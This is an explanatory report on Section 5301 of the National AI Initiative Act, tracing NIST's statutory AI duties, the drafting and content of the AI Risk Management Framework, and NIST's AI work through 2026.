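# Section 5301 of the National AI Initiative Act: NIST's mandate to write an AI risk management framework

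## Where the mandate came from and what the statute says

Section 5301 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) its main duties on artificial intelligence. In it, Congress told NIST to work on a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, help set technical standards, and publish good practices for sharing and documenting data. The section became law on January 1, 2021, as part of that year's defense authorization act, which sets military policy. Its best-known result is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023.

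Section 5301 added section 22A to the NIST Act, the statute that establishes the agency. "Section 5301" refers to what Congress enacted in 2021, and "section 22A" refers to the current provision, which includes one amendment from 2022. It appears in the U.S. Code at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1.

### What NIST is, and what it cannot do

NIST is a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. Congress founded it in 1901 because American industry had what WBDG, a reference site on building design, calls a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged well behind Britain's and Germany's. NIST describes itself on its *About Us* page as a "non-regulatory Federal agency". Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Commerce and Trade*, lists thirteen functions for it. They include keeping the national standards of measurement, helping industry develop technology, advising on technical problems and coordinating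 work on standards. None of the thirteen lets NIST inspect companies, fine them or write binding rules for them. NIST also has no control over how other federal agencies handle standardization, according to StandardsPortal.org's *U.S. Standards System*.

A plausible reason for giving large tasks to an agency this weak is that companies hold much of the knowledge that goes into technical standards, and they share it more readily with an agency that cannot penalize them. Congress put this arrangement into law in December 2014, when it told NIST to support voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The same provision of the U.S. Code bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using the information NIST receives for that work to regulate anyone.

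The AI provision repeats several phrases from the 2014 cybersecurity text, including "standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures, and processes", with the words in the same order. Whoever drafted the AI provision almost certainly started from the 2014 text.

### From an executive order to a defense bill

NIST's AI assignment began with a February 2019 executive order. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the order directed the agency to plan how the federal government should engage in developing technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. NIST delivered the plan that August. A president can rescind an executive order, but a statute stays in force until Congress changes it. In January 2025, the new administration rescinded a 2023 order on AI that had given NIST much more to do.

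In May 2019 Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced S. 1558, the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019). Its NIST section covered measurements, benchmarks and meetings with outside experts, but the bill had no risk framework. The section also required a report to Congress on those meetings within two years.

The framework mandate came from H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the chair and the senior Republican of the House Science Committee, introduced the bill on March 12, 2020. The bill's findings included a "lack of standards and benchmarking" for evaluating AI systems before and after deployment. IBM endorsed the bill and singled out the NIST framework as a reason, according to the committee's page on *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*.

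On June 4, Senators Cory Gardner, Gary Peters and Roger Wicker introduced S. 3891, the *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2020* (2020). This bill supplied the heading "Sec. 22A", a mission statement for NIST and a duty to take part in standards bodies. Its authorization of $250 million a year for a national AI research program at NIST did not survive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2020), praised the bill's support for "voluntary, consensus-based standards". The Senate Commerce Committee approved a revised text on July 22, the last action listed on LegiScan's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2020* page.

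H.R. 6216 passed as part of the annual defense bill. Representative Kendra Horn of Oklahoma offered a version of it as an amendment on July 1, 2020, while the House Armed Services Committee was working on the defense bill. The amendment log of the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) describes it in a single line. The House passed the defense bill on July 21, and the Senate passed its own version on November 16. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a common text, which was 4,517 pages long according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. When the House approved it in December, Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate Commerce Committee for its contribution (House Science Committee, *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative*, 2020).

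President Donald Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto on December 28, and the Senate followed on January 1, 2021, by 81 votes to 13, according to LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* page.

### How the text changed on the way

The enacted section combines text from two bills. Its heading, mission and standards-bodies subsection follow the Senate bill nearly word for word. The rest comes, with changes, from the NIST section of H.R. 6216, the House bill.

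| Subject | H.R. 6216 as introduced | Section 22A as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Research support, datasets, institutes, standards support | The Director "shall" do these | The Director "may" do these |
| Risks in the framework | Risks "to" AI systems | Risks "from" AI systems |
| Trustworthiness | Define its "aspects and levels" | Define its "aspects" |
| Help with using the framework | "Guidance and implementation steps" | No counterpart |
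| Case studies | "Sector-specific" | Of any kind |
| International standards | Align "to the fullest extent possible" | Align "as appropriate" |
| What the framework may not require | Specific solutions; specific products or services | Specific products or services |
| Dataset documentation | Datasets involving human characteristics | All datasets used to train AI |

The first change is the most important. The law allows NIST to carry out the research behind its standards, while the House bill would have required it to.

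The House text referred to risks "to" AI systems, while the enacted text refers to risks "from" them. The first kind includes an attacker corrupting a system's training data, and the second includes a hiring tool wrongly turning people away. The House wording suits a cybersecurity text, which aims to protect the machine. The House sponsors had not necessarily overlooked harm to people, since their list of trustworthy properties already included fairness and bias, but the enacted wording clearly places such harm within the framework.

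Congress also removed some of the limits on NIST, though this matters little because nobody has to follow the framework. The 2014 cybersecurity text prohibits NIST from requiring specific solutions, specific products or services, or a particular way of designing or manufacturing them. H.R. 6216 kept two of these three prohibitions, and the enacted law keeps one.

Taken together, the edits widened what NIST's AI work could cover and loosened what NIST had to do about it.

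### Duties and permissions in section 22A

In a statute, "shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission, and section 22A uses both throughout. The current text is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

Subsection (a) sets out NIST's mission, all of it mandatory. NIST must advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" and related methods for AI. It must also support the development of a risk-mitigation framework, technical standards that promote trustworthy AI, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias. The subsection sets no deadlines, and because it says "support the development of", NIST can meet that duty by helping others.

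Subsection (b) holds the permissions. The Director of NIST may:

- support measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI;
- produce curated, privacy-protected datasets for AI research and use;
- support one or more of the AI research institutes that the Act creates elsewhere;
- engage in developing voluntary consensus standards, including international ones;
- sign contracts and make grants for this work.

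A voluntary consensus standard is one that interested parties agree on in an open body and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. The research item lists nine suggested topics, including resistance to adversarial attacks, auditing mechanisms, specialized chips and model documentation. The ninth is anything else the Director considers critical. Much of what people now call AI safety testing fits under this list, so NIST has been authorized but never required to do it since 2021.

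Subsection (c), on the framework, is the longest duty and has a two-year deadline.

Subsection (d), which again sets no deadline, requires NIST to participate in developing AI standards and specifications so that they promote trustworthy systems, reflect the state of the technology, and result from transparent processes open to all stakeholders.

Subsections (e) and (f) each set a one-year deadline of January 1, 2022. Under (e), the Director must develop guidance to help companies, federally funded research centers and federal agencies set up voluntary data-sharing arrangements. The guidance must include partnership models that give each side a reason to share. Under (f), the Director must develop best practices for datasets used to train AI. These must include privacy and security standards for datasets with human characteristics, and standards for metadata that describes where the data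 came from, why the dataset was created, which uses its owner has authorized, and which populations it includes or leaves out.

Subsection (g), which Congress added in 2022, permits NIST to establish testbeds. Subsection (h), the last, authorizes appropriations for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. An authorization states how much Congress may later provide, but NIST can spend only what a separate appropriations law gives it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *CHIPS and Science Act Summary* describes this separate step for the 2022 law.

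### The framework and its six requirements

Under subsection (c) the Director works with public and private organizations, among them the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The framework that results shall meet six requirements:

1. It identifies and provides standards, guidelines, best practices, methods and procedures for developing trustworthy AI systems, for assessing how trustworthy a system is, and for mitigating risks from AI systems.
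2. It establishes common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. Congress named twelve (safety, security, privacy, fairness, bias, ethics, transparency, explainability, interpretability, robustness, validation and verification) and left room for others that are common to all sectors.
3. It provides case studies of organizations putting the framework into practice.
4. It aligns with international standards, "as appropriate".
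5. It incorporates voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices.
6. It does not require anyone to use specific information or communications technology products or services.

The second requirement matters more than it seems to, because section 22A uses "trustworthy" throughout and Congress never defined it. NIST had to work out what the word means and how to organize the twelve terms, which are a loose collection. Bias, for example, is a defect, while validation is something engineers do to a system.

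Three phrases in the opening sentence of subsection (c) decide how firmly all this binds the agency.

The Director "shall work to develop" the framework within two years, whereas in subsections (e) and (f) the Director "shall" develop the guidance. Read literally, the framework provision requires only effort by the January 1, 2023 deadline, so an agency with a half-finished draft on that date would have complied. NIST has not relied on this reading. Its list of mandates describes the Act as directing it to "develop" a framework, omitting "work to", and it published version 1.0 later in January 2023.

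NIST must also "periodically update" the framework, but the statute doesn't say how often. The Act does set intervals for other duties. A committee of federal agencies must update its strategic plan for AI at least every three years, and an advisory committee must report at least that often (see the copy in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act*, 2021). Without a set interval for the framework, it is hard to say when NIST is late with an update.

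The framework is "voluntary", so no company breaks section 22A by ignoring it. But the section doesn't stop a state legislature, another agency or a customer from making use of the framework a condition of something else. Congress also did not repeat the 2014 ban on using shared information for regulation, so the text gives a company that helps NIST with AI less protection than one that helps it with cybersecurity.

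Subsection (a)(2) refers to a "risk-mitigation framework" for deploying AI systems, and subsection (c) refers to a "risk management framework" for trustworthy AI systems. The first phrase comes from S. 3891 and the second from H.R. 6216, and the negotiators kept both. NIST treats them as one assignment, though a reader could take them for two documents because neither subsection refers to the other.

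### The definition of AI, and whom NIST must consult

Section 5002 of the Act defines artificial intelligence, a term Section 22A leaves undefined. The definition, reproduced in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, describes AI as a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of human-defined objectives. Such a system uses input from machines and people to perceive an environment, builds a model from those perceptions through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action.

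This definition of AI came from H.R. 6216. S. 1558 had a five-part definition that included systems "designed to think or act like a human". The enacted version describes what a system does, without comparing it to a human. It doesn't list generated text or images among a system's outputs, which reflects when it was written. The executive order of October 2023 adopted the definition and added a separate one for generative AI. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that no single definition of AI is widely agreed upon.

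Section 5302, the next section of the Act, requires the NIST Director to seek input on the work under 22A from university researchers, companies, federal agencies and laboratories, state, tribal and local governments, and civil society groups. It separately names experts in social science, technology ethics and law. The Director must also provide an opportunity for public comment on guidelines and best practices, but only "as appropriate". These requirements are codified at 15 U.S.C. 9441, *Stakeholder outreach*.

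### The 2022 changes

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 9, 2022, best known for its subsidies to semiconductor makers, touched NIST's AI mandate twice.

It inserted the testbed subsection, which allows the Director to establish testbeds, including virtual ones, with universities, companies and other agencies. The testbeds are meant to examine the weaknesses and conditions that lead AI systems to fail or expose them to attack. Two years earlier, S. 3891 would have required NIST to run at least one.

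The other change stands outside section 22A, at 42 U.S.C. 18937, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. There Congress provided that the Director "shall continue" to support AI development and shall carry out the activities of the 2020 Act. It listed five means:

- expanding NIST's staff and research infrastructure;
- supporting measurement research for AI chips;
- supporting standards for safe and trustworthy systems;
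- "creating a framework for managing risks";
- publishing cybersecurity tools and best practices for AI.

The 2022 text restores a little of what the negotiators took out in 2020. For example, it requires research on chips, which section 22A only permits. It also refers to "creating" a framework, which is firmer wording than working to develop one, although it sets no deadline of its own.

### What the text leaves out

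Section 22A contains no enforcement provision. It does not require companies to adopt the framework, submit models for testing or report accidents, and it gives NIST no power to demand information. Every "shall" in the section applies to NIST or its Director, and the section specifies no consequence if NIST misses a deadline.

The section has no expiry date. The wider National AI Initiative ends ten years after enactment, at the start of 2031, but Congress put NIST's duties in the NIST Act, so that limit does not appear to apply to them. The section authorizes funding only through fiscal year 2025.

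Congress also did not require a report on results. By contrast, the section just before 22A in the NIST Act, on computer security research, provides for an outside review in the program's fifth year, followed by a report to Congress. S. 1558 had at least required a report on outreach. For AI, NIST has only its general duty under 15 U.S.C. 278i to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. In 2017, Congress had removed from that section a requirement for a three-year planning document with annual updates. The 2020 Act provides for a yearly budget report on the whole Initiative, broken down by department. That report can show what the Commerce Department spent on AI, but not whether anyone used what NIST produced.

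## How NIST turned the mandate into the January 2023 framework

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF on January 26, 2023, after about eighteen months of public drafting and 25 days after the statutory deadline. The framework lists 72 outcomes for organizations that build or use AI, such as having a way to switch off a system that does not work as intended. It covers most of what Congress asked for in subsection (c), but it contains no case studies and sets no limit on how much risk a system may pose.

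### A second request from Congress

The House Appropriations Committee also asked for a framework in July 2020, while the defense bill was still pending. Its request was in House Report 116-455, which accompanied the 2021 spending bill for the Commerce Department. The committee recommended at least $10 million more for NIST's AI research than in 2020. It told NIST to use money from that increase to set up a process with outside groups and identify the steps needed for a framework on the "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness" of AI systems. NIST had 180 days from enactment to establish the process and a timeline, and had to send the committee biannual updates until the framework was public.

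Agencies that depend on the committee for money have good reason to follow its reports, even though a committee report is not a statute. The report also provided some of the supervision that section 5301 lacks. The spending law took effect on December 27, 2020, so the 180 days ran out in late June 2021. NIST took its first formal public step about a month later, citing the report and section 5301 as its instructions.

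### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register (2021) on July 29, 2021. Replies were due on August 19, but NIST later extended the deadline to September 15. In the notice, NIST proposed most of the framework's design. The framework would be voluntary, suit organizations of every size and sector, and work under any country's laws. It would offer a "catalog of outcomes and approaches" instead of uniform requirements. NIST planned to copy the open process behind its earlier cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. NIST also admitted that defining trustworthiness in testable ways "remains a work in progress".

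NIST discussed the replies at a first workshop on October 19–21, 2021, for which it had prepared a draft taxonomy of AI risks. More than 800 people joined on the first day, according to NIST.

NIST then published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* on December 13, 2021, and took comments until January 25, 2022. The paper gave "early 2023" as the target for version 1.0, so NIST was already planning to finish on or just after the statutory date of January 1, 2023.

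NIST released the first full draft on March 17, 2022. It held a second workshop on March 29–31, which also covered bias in AI, and took comments until April 29. The draft sorted the traits of trustworthy AI into three groups: technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. According to *NIST Publishes an Initial Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (Growley, Cliffe and colleagues, 2022), NIST warned that the framework would not be a checklist and that nobody should use it to certify an AI system.

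In the second draft, of August 18, 2022, NIST listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of them was "fair – and bias is managed", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on second draft AI Risk Management Framework*. In version 1.0, NIST changed this to "fair with harmful bias managed" and explained that bias is not always negative.

Along with the second draft, NIST released the Playbook, an online collection of suggested actions for reaching the framework's outcomes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) explains that organizations can choose the actions that suit them and submit their own suggestions. A NIST spokesperson told FedScoop (2022) that the first edition covered only two of the framework's four functions. NIST produced the Playbook without a specific order from Congress, which had dropped the House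 bill's call for such guidance.

Comments on the second draft closed on September 29, and NIST held its third workshop on October 18–19. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page on public engagement. NIST also promised a formal review of the framework by 2028, a deadline Congress had not set.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Trustworthy AI, which Congress left undefined, has seven characteristics:

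- valid and reliable: evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it keeps doing so without failure under the expected conditions;
- safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and unauthorized access, and it recovers from unexpected events or fails gracefully;
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results;
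- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means for them;
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data;
- fair with harmful bias managed: its developers and users address discrimination and other harmful bias.

NIST made validity and reliability the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy. It linked accountability and transparency to all the others.

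The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are scarce, and that can affect fairness. NIST told organizations to resolve such conflicts openly and in light of how they will use the system, but it did not rank the characteristics.

### Four functions

The working part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions. NIST divided each function into categories and each category into subcategories. A subcategory is a short statement of a result, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

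| Function | What an organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about those risks, and does it | 4 | 13 |

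The Govern function applies across the whole organization, while Map, Measure and Manage usually apply to a particular system. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern, continue with Map and then repeat the functions as the system changes. It doesn't expect everyone to use all 72 subcategories.

### An example: screening résumés

Suppose an employer wants to buy a tool that reads résumés and decides which applicants a recruiter will see. The details are invented, but the subcategories are real.

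The employer starts with Govern. Its lawyers write down which employment and privacy laws apply (Govern 1.1), and the head of personnel takes responsibility for the decision to use the tool (Govern 2.3). Because the tool comes from a vendor, the employer also needs a policy on third-party risks (Govern 6.1). It plans to have recruiters read every résumé if the tool fails (Govern 6.2).

Under Map, it records that the tool's only purpose is to shortlist applicants for office jobs (Map 1.1). It then sets its risk tolerance by deciding that no group of applicants may pass the screen at less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate (Map 1.5). It also documents what the tool cannot judge, such as unusual careers (Map 2.2), and estimates how likely the tool is to reject qualified people and how much harm that would do (Map 5.1).

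The employer begins Measure by testing the tool on 2,000 old applications. It checks whether the tool's choices match those of experienced recruiters (Measure 2.5) and whether the tool treats groups fairly (Measure 2.11). The tool passes 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women, so the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which is below the employer's limit. Staff who did not help set up the tool review the result (Measure 1.3) and find that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment. The employer has no data on disability, so it records that it cannot run the same comparison for disabled applicants (Measure 1.1).

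The Manage function covers the response to the risk, which the employer can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept (Manage 1.3). The employer asks the vendor to stop the tool from using employment gaps. In a second trial, the tool passes 28 percent of men and 26 percent of women, and the employer decides to go ahead (Manage 1.1). The employer names someone with the power to switch the tool off (Manage 2.4) and gives rejected applicants a way to appeal (Manage 4.1). If the problem returns, the employer must tell the people affected (Manage 4.3).

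The framework helps here mostly by making the employer ask questions early and write down the answers. Every number in the example, including the 80 percent limit, came from the employer.

### Version 1.0 against the statute

Subsection (c), as codified in the U.S. Code, lists six requirements for the framework. Version 1.0 fully meets one, fails one, and meets the other four to some degree.

| Requirement | NIST's response | Met? |
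|---|---|---|
| (1) Provide standards, practices and methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and mitigating its risks | 72 outcomes, with suggested actions in the Playbook, but few specific tests | Partly, in version 1.0 |
| (2) Establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness | Definitions or descriptions of ten of the twelve terms Congress named | Mostly, in version 1.0 |
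| (3) Provide case studies of the framework in use | None; NIST invited outside organizations to contribute use cases | Not in version 1.0 |
| (4) Align with international standards, as appropriate | Definitions from international bodies, plus tables matching the framework to other documents | Largely, in version 1.0 |
| (5) Incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices | Standards quoted mainly for definitions; industry input through comments and workshops | Partly, in version 1.0 |
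| (6) Not require specific technology products or services | No required products | Yes, in version 1.0 |

On the first requirement, NIST is strongest on process and weakest on assessment. Measure 2.11 calls for employers to evaluate fairness and bias but doesn't specify which fairness metric to use or how large a sample they need. This is because, as NIST acknowledged in version 1.0, experts did not yet agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness.

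The two terms NIST left undefined are "ethics" and "verification". NIST repeatedly uses "verification" in a standard phrase about testing but never explains how it differs from validation. It had given a reason for caution about ethics in the 2021 request for information, where it wrote that ethical values have no objective standard because they depend on a society's norms and laws. NIST also added terms that Congress had not named, including accountability, reliability and resilience.

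The clearest gap is the lack of case studies. A full draft had been public for ten months, so a company or agency could have tried it and reported the results, although NIST had some excuse because no one could have implemented the final framework before it was published. NIST asked for such examples in August 2022. Version 1.0 instead describes "profiles", which set out how an organization might apply the framework to a particular use, and mentions hiring and fair housing as possible subjects without supplying either profile. A case study would show what happened when an organization applied the framework, including what it cost and which steps were useless. NIST must also update the framework, so it can still meet the case study requirement in a later version.

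NIST went further in aligning the framework with international standards, though mainly in vocabulary. It took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from a 2022 document of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body for electrical standards. It also used ISO texts for risk management and validation. Its description of an AI system's life cycle, from design to daily use, comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. NIST also publishes "crosswalks", which match parts of the framework to parts of other documents.

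NIST adapted its definition of AI from the OECD and ISO instead of using the one in the Act. It left out the Act's reference to human-defined objectives and wrote "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The words "such as" allow the definition to cover generated text and images.

This shared vocabulary lets engineers at a company that works in several countries use one set of terms. But a company that follows the AI RMF doesn't necessarily satisfy an international standard. The same limit applies to the fifth requirement. Map 3.4, for instance, refers to "relevant technical standards and certifications" but names none.

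### The data duties and testing for bias

The data-sharing guidance and the best practices for training datasets were due on January 1, 2022, a year before the framework. NIST appears to have missed both deadlines.

The best evidence is NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 1, 2022, two months after the deadline. It describes a May 2021 workshop with the National Science Foundation, where officials and researchers looked for secure ways to open up federal datasets, but it mentions no finished guidance on data sharing or documentation. The omission isn't conclusive, because the report is mainly about NIST's 2019 standards plan, but the report also lists both NIST's publications on trustworthy AI and the agency's new duties under section 5301.

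Version 1.0 falls well short of the metadata standards Congress described. NIST did advise organizations to track where training data came from, and it listed documenting a dataset's metadata among the tasks of people who design AI systems.

NIST did more work on bias. It held a workshop on the subject in August 2020, before the Act passed, and in March 2022 it published Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside the first draft of the framework.

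NIST divided bias into three kinds in that publication. Statistical bias comes from errors such as unrepresentative samples, and the employer's comparison of men and women could reveal it. Human bias includes a recruiter's habit of trusting a score without reading the résumé. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, as when past hiring practices shaped the records a tool learned from. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on the framework, argued that efforts to fix AI bias concentrated on the statistical kind and overlooked the other two. Tabassi's testimony to Congress in the fall of 2023, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, described planned evaluations and datasets that would let developers check their systems for harms before release.

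The publication gives preliminary guidance, as its title suggests, and an employer could not use it as a ready-made test. But Congress told NIST only to "support the development" of standards for testing, and this work reasonably counts as support.

### No pass marks

The main criticism of the AI RMF is that NIST set no risk tolerances or pass marks, so an organization cannot use the framework to prove that its AI is acceptable. Suppose a second employer buys the same résumé tool and sets its limit at 65 percent instead of 80. The original version of the tool, which passes women at 70 percent of the men's rate, meets that limit. Both employers have followed Map 1.5 by determining and documenting their risk tolerance. An auditor could check that each one kept to its own limit, but nothing in the framework would show that 65 percent was too low.

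NIST said that acceptable risk depends on the context and the law. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation could be deadly in a medical device. NIST therefore told organizations to follow existing legal and professional rules on risk, and to "define reasonable risk tolerance" where no such rules exist. It conceded that the framework may not be ready to use in settings where people cannot yet agree on risk tolerances.

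Version 1.0 does contain one general stopping rule. If severe harm is occurring or imminent, or "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advised organizations to safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk. But it gave no test for when a risk is catastrophic, so the developer makes that judgment as well.

NIST argues convincingly against one threshold for all AI, but less convincingly against thresholds for particular uses. It could have suggested voluntary thresholds in a hiring profile, for example. Its reply helps least where no law sets a limit, because the organization that profits from a system then decides how much risk other people should bear.

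The gap matters more once the framework has legal consequences. When version 1.0 came out, the lawyer Andrew Burt predicted in AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* that it would "set the standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect. Burt thought plaintiffs could easily accuse a company of negligence if its practices were far from NIST's. Texas has since gone further with an AI law that gives companies a legal defense if they comply with the AI RMF or another recognized framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*. California instead requires developers of advanced AI to disclose whether and how far they use national and international standards. This suits the AI RMF better, because a company can describe how it used the framework, but it is hard to say what complying with it means when NIST lets each user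 choose among the 72 subcategories.

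## NIST's AI work since 2023 and how far it rests on the statute

Since 2023, presidents have chosen most of NIST's AI projects. Section 22A authorizes nearly all of this work but leaves much of it optional, so NIST has often started a project because an executive order or a White House plan called for it. When President Trump revoked the most important of these orders in January 2025, NIST was no longer bound by the order's deadlines, but it kept its legal authority for almost everything it was doing.

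### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register 2023). According to NIST's list of its mandates, Biden directed the agency to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development, synthetic content (media that AI has produced or altered) and international standards work. NIST also had to make testing environments available. Section 22A already covered most of these subjects in general terms. The order made the tasks specific and set deadlines, such as 270 days for the generative AI guidance.

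On November 1, 2023, the Commerce Department announced that, at the president's direction, it would create the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced AI models and develop guidance on their risks. Section 22A permits this kind of research and lets NIST sign contracts for it, but neither the section nor Biden's order mentions an institute.

NIST cannot demand access to a company's models, so the institute had to negotiate for it. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. NIST also organized a consortium of outside groups to support the institute, again on the administration's instructions. It started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, according to The National (2026).

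### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published the Generative AI Profile on July 26, 2024, 270 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The profile applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. It rests on both the order and the statute. NIST wrote that it had prepared the profile under the order, and the profile extends the framework that Congress required.

The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated false output. Others include help with making biological or chemical weapons, leaks of personal data, harmful bias, environmental damage, and threats to "information integrity" such as mass-produced disinformation.

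NIST suggested just over 200 actions for dealing with these risks, each attached to a subcategory of the AI RMF. Under Measure 2.5, for example, which calls for an organization to show that a system is valid and reliable, NIST warned against judging a generative system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. A company whose chatbot had answered ten sample questions correctly would need to test it much more widely. Neither the profile nor the AI RMF sets a limit on how many errors are acceptable.

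### What the January 2025 rescission changed

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan within 180 days. Its stated aim is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He also ordered a review of any actions under Biden's order that might conflict with this policy.

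The rescission did not by itself withdraw anything NIST had published. NIST still lists the Generative AI Profile on its framework page.

The White House released the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. It recommends policy actions, many of them for NIST, but does not have the force of a statute. The table shows what was left to support each of the five tasks from Biden's order.

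| Task in Executive Order 14110 | Support in statute | Support in the Action Plan, as NIST summarizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on generative AI | Duty to develop and update the framework, section 22A(c) | Revising the AI RMF and evaluating advanced models |
| Secure software development | Duty to publish cybersecurity tools and best practices for AI, 42 U.S.C. 18937 | "Secure-by-design" AI |
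| Synthetic content | None in section 22A; a research duty in the IOGAN Act | Synthetic media in the legal system |
| International standards work | Duty to participate in developing standards, section 22A(d) | None listed |
| Testing environments | Permission to establish testbeds, section 22A(g) | An "AI evaluations ecosystem" |

NIST could lawfully have stopped its work on testbeds in January 2025, because section 22A permits that work but does not require it. It had to keep taking part in standards work, which is a legal duty. Work on synthetic content had the weakest statutory support of the five. The IOGAN Act of December 2020 requires NIST to support research on standards for examining such content, but it does not require the broader guidance Biden wanted.

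Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department. Their reports had to include the results of safety tests based on NIST's guidance. This requirement was the only part of the arrangement that bound companies. It ended with the order, nothing replaced it, and Section 22A gives NIST no power to bring it back.

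### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at Trump's direction, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress passed no law on the change. CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements, with more emphasis on foreign AI systems and on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed leading American models in performance and security.

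The Action Plan gave this work a second source of support by calling for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of advanced models. But the commerce secretary had the power to rename the center and probably has the power to close it too. Section 22A would still permit the testing but would not require NIST to keep a center for it, which is why some members of Congress want to write CAISI into law.

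In 2026 NIST renamed the consortium too. It set up six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI and said that "reorienting the consortium" would help it carry out the Action Plan, The National reported.

### Profiles, testing and incidents in 2026

In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, and it discussed the draft at a workshop the next month. The draft combines the AI RMF with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, according to the National Law Review. It covers attackers' use of AI, for example to send more convincing fraudulent emails, and the use of AI to detect such attacks.

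On April 7, 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The finished profile will suggest practices for operators of essential services to follow when they use AI. It rests on section 22A because it is a profile of the AI RMF. The Action Plan also supports it by calling for stronger cybersecurity in critical infrastructure.

Trump gave NIST only a minor role in the testing program he ordered on June 2, 2026. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's Director. The NSA's director decides which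 models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The same agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework, separate from the AI RMF, for access to those models. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. The government has therefore returned to examining powerful models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and security agencies are in charge.

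In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform for grading AI models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will supply exclusive test data for selected areas. Exclusive data are useful because a model trained on a public test can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. The platform fits the Action Plan's call for an evaluations ecosystem, and section 22A permits it as measurement research.

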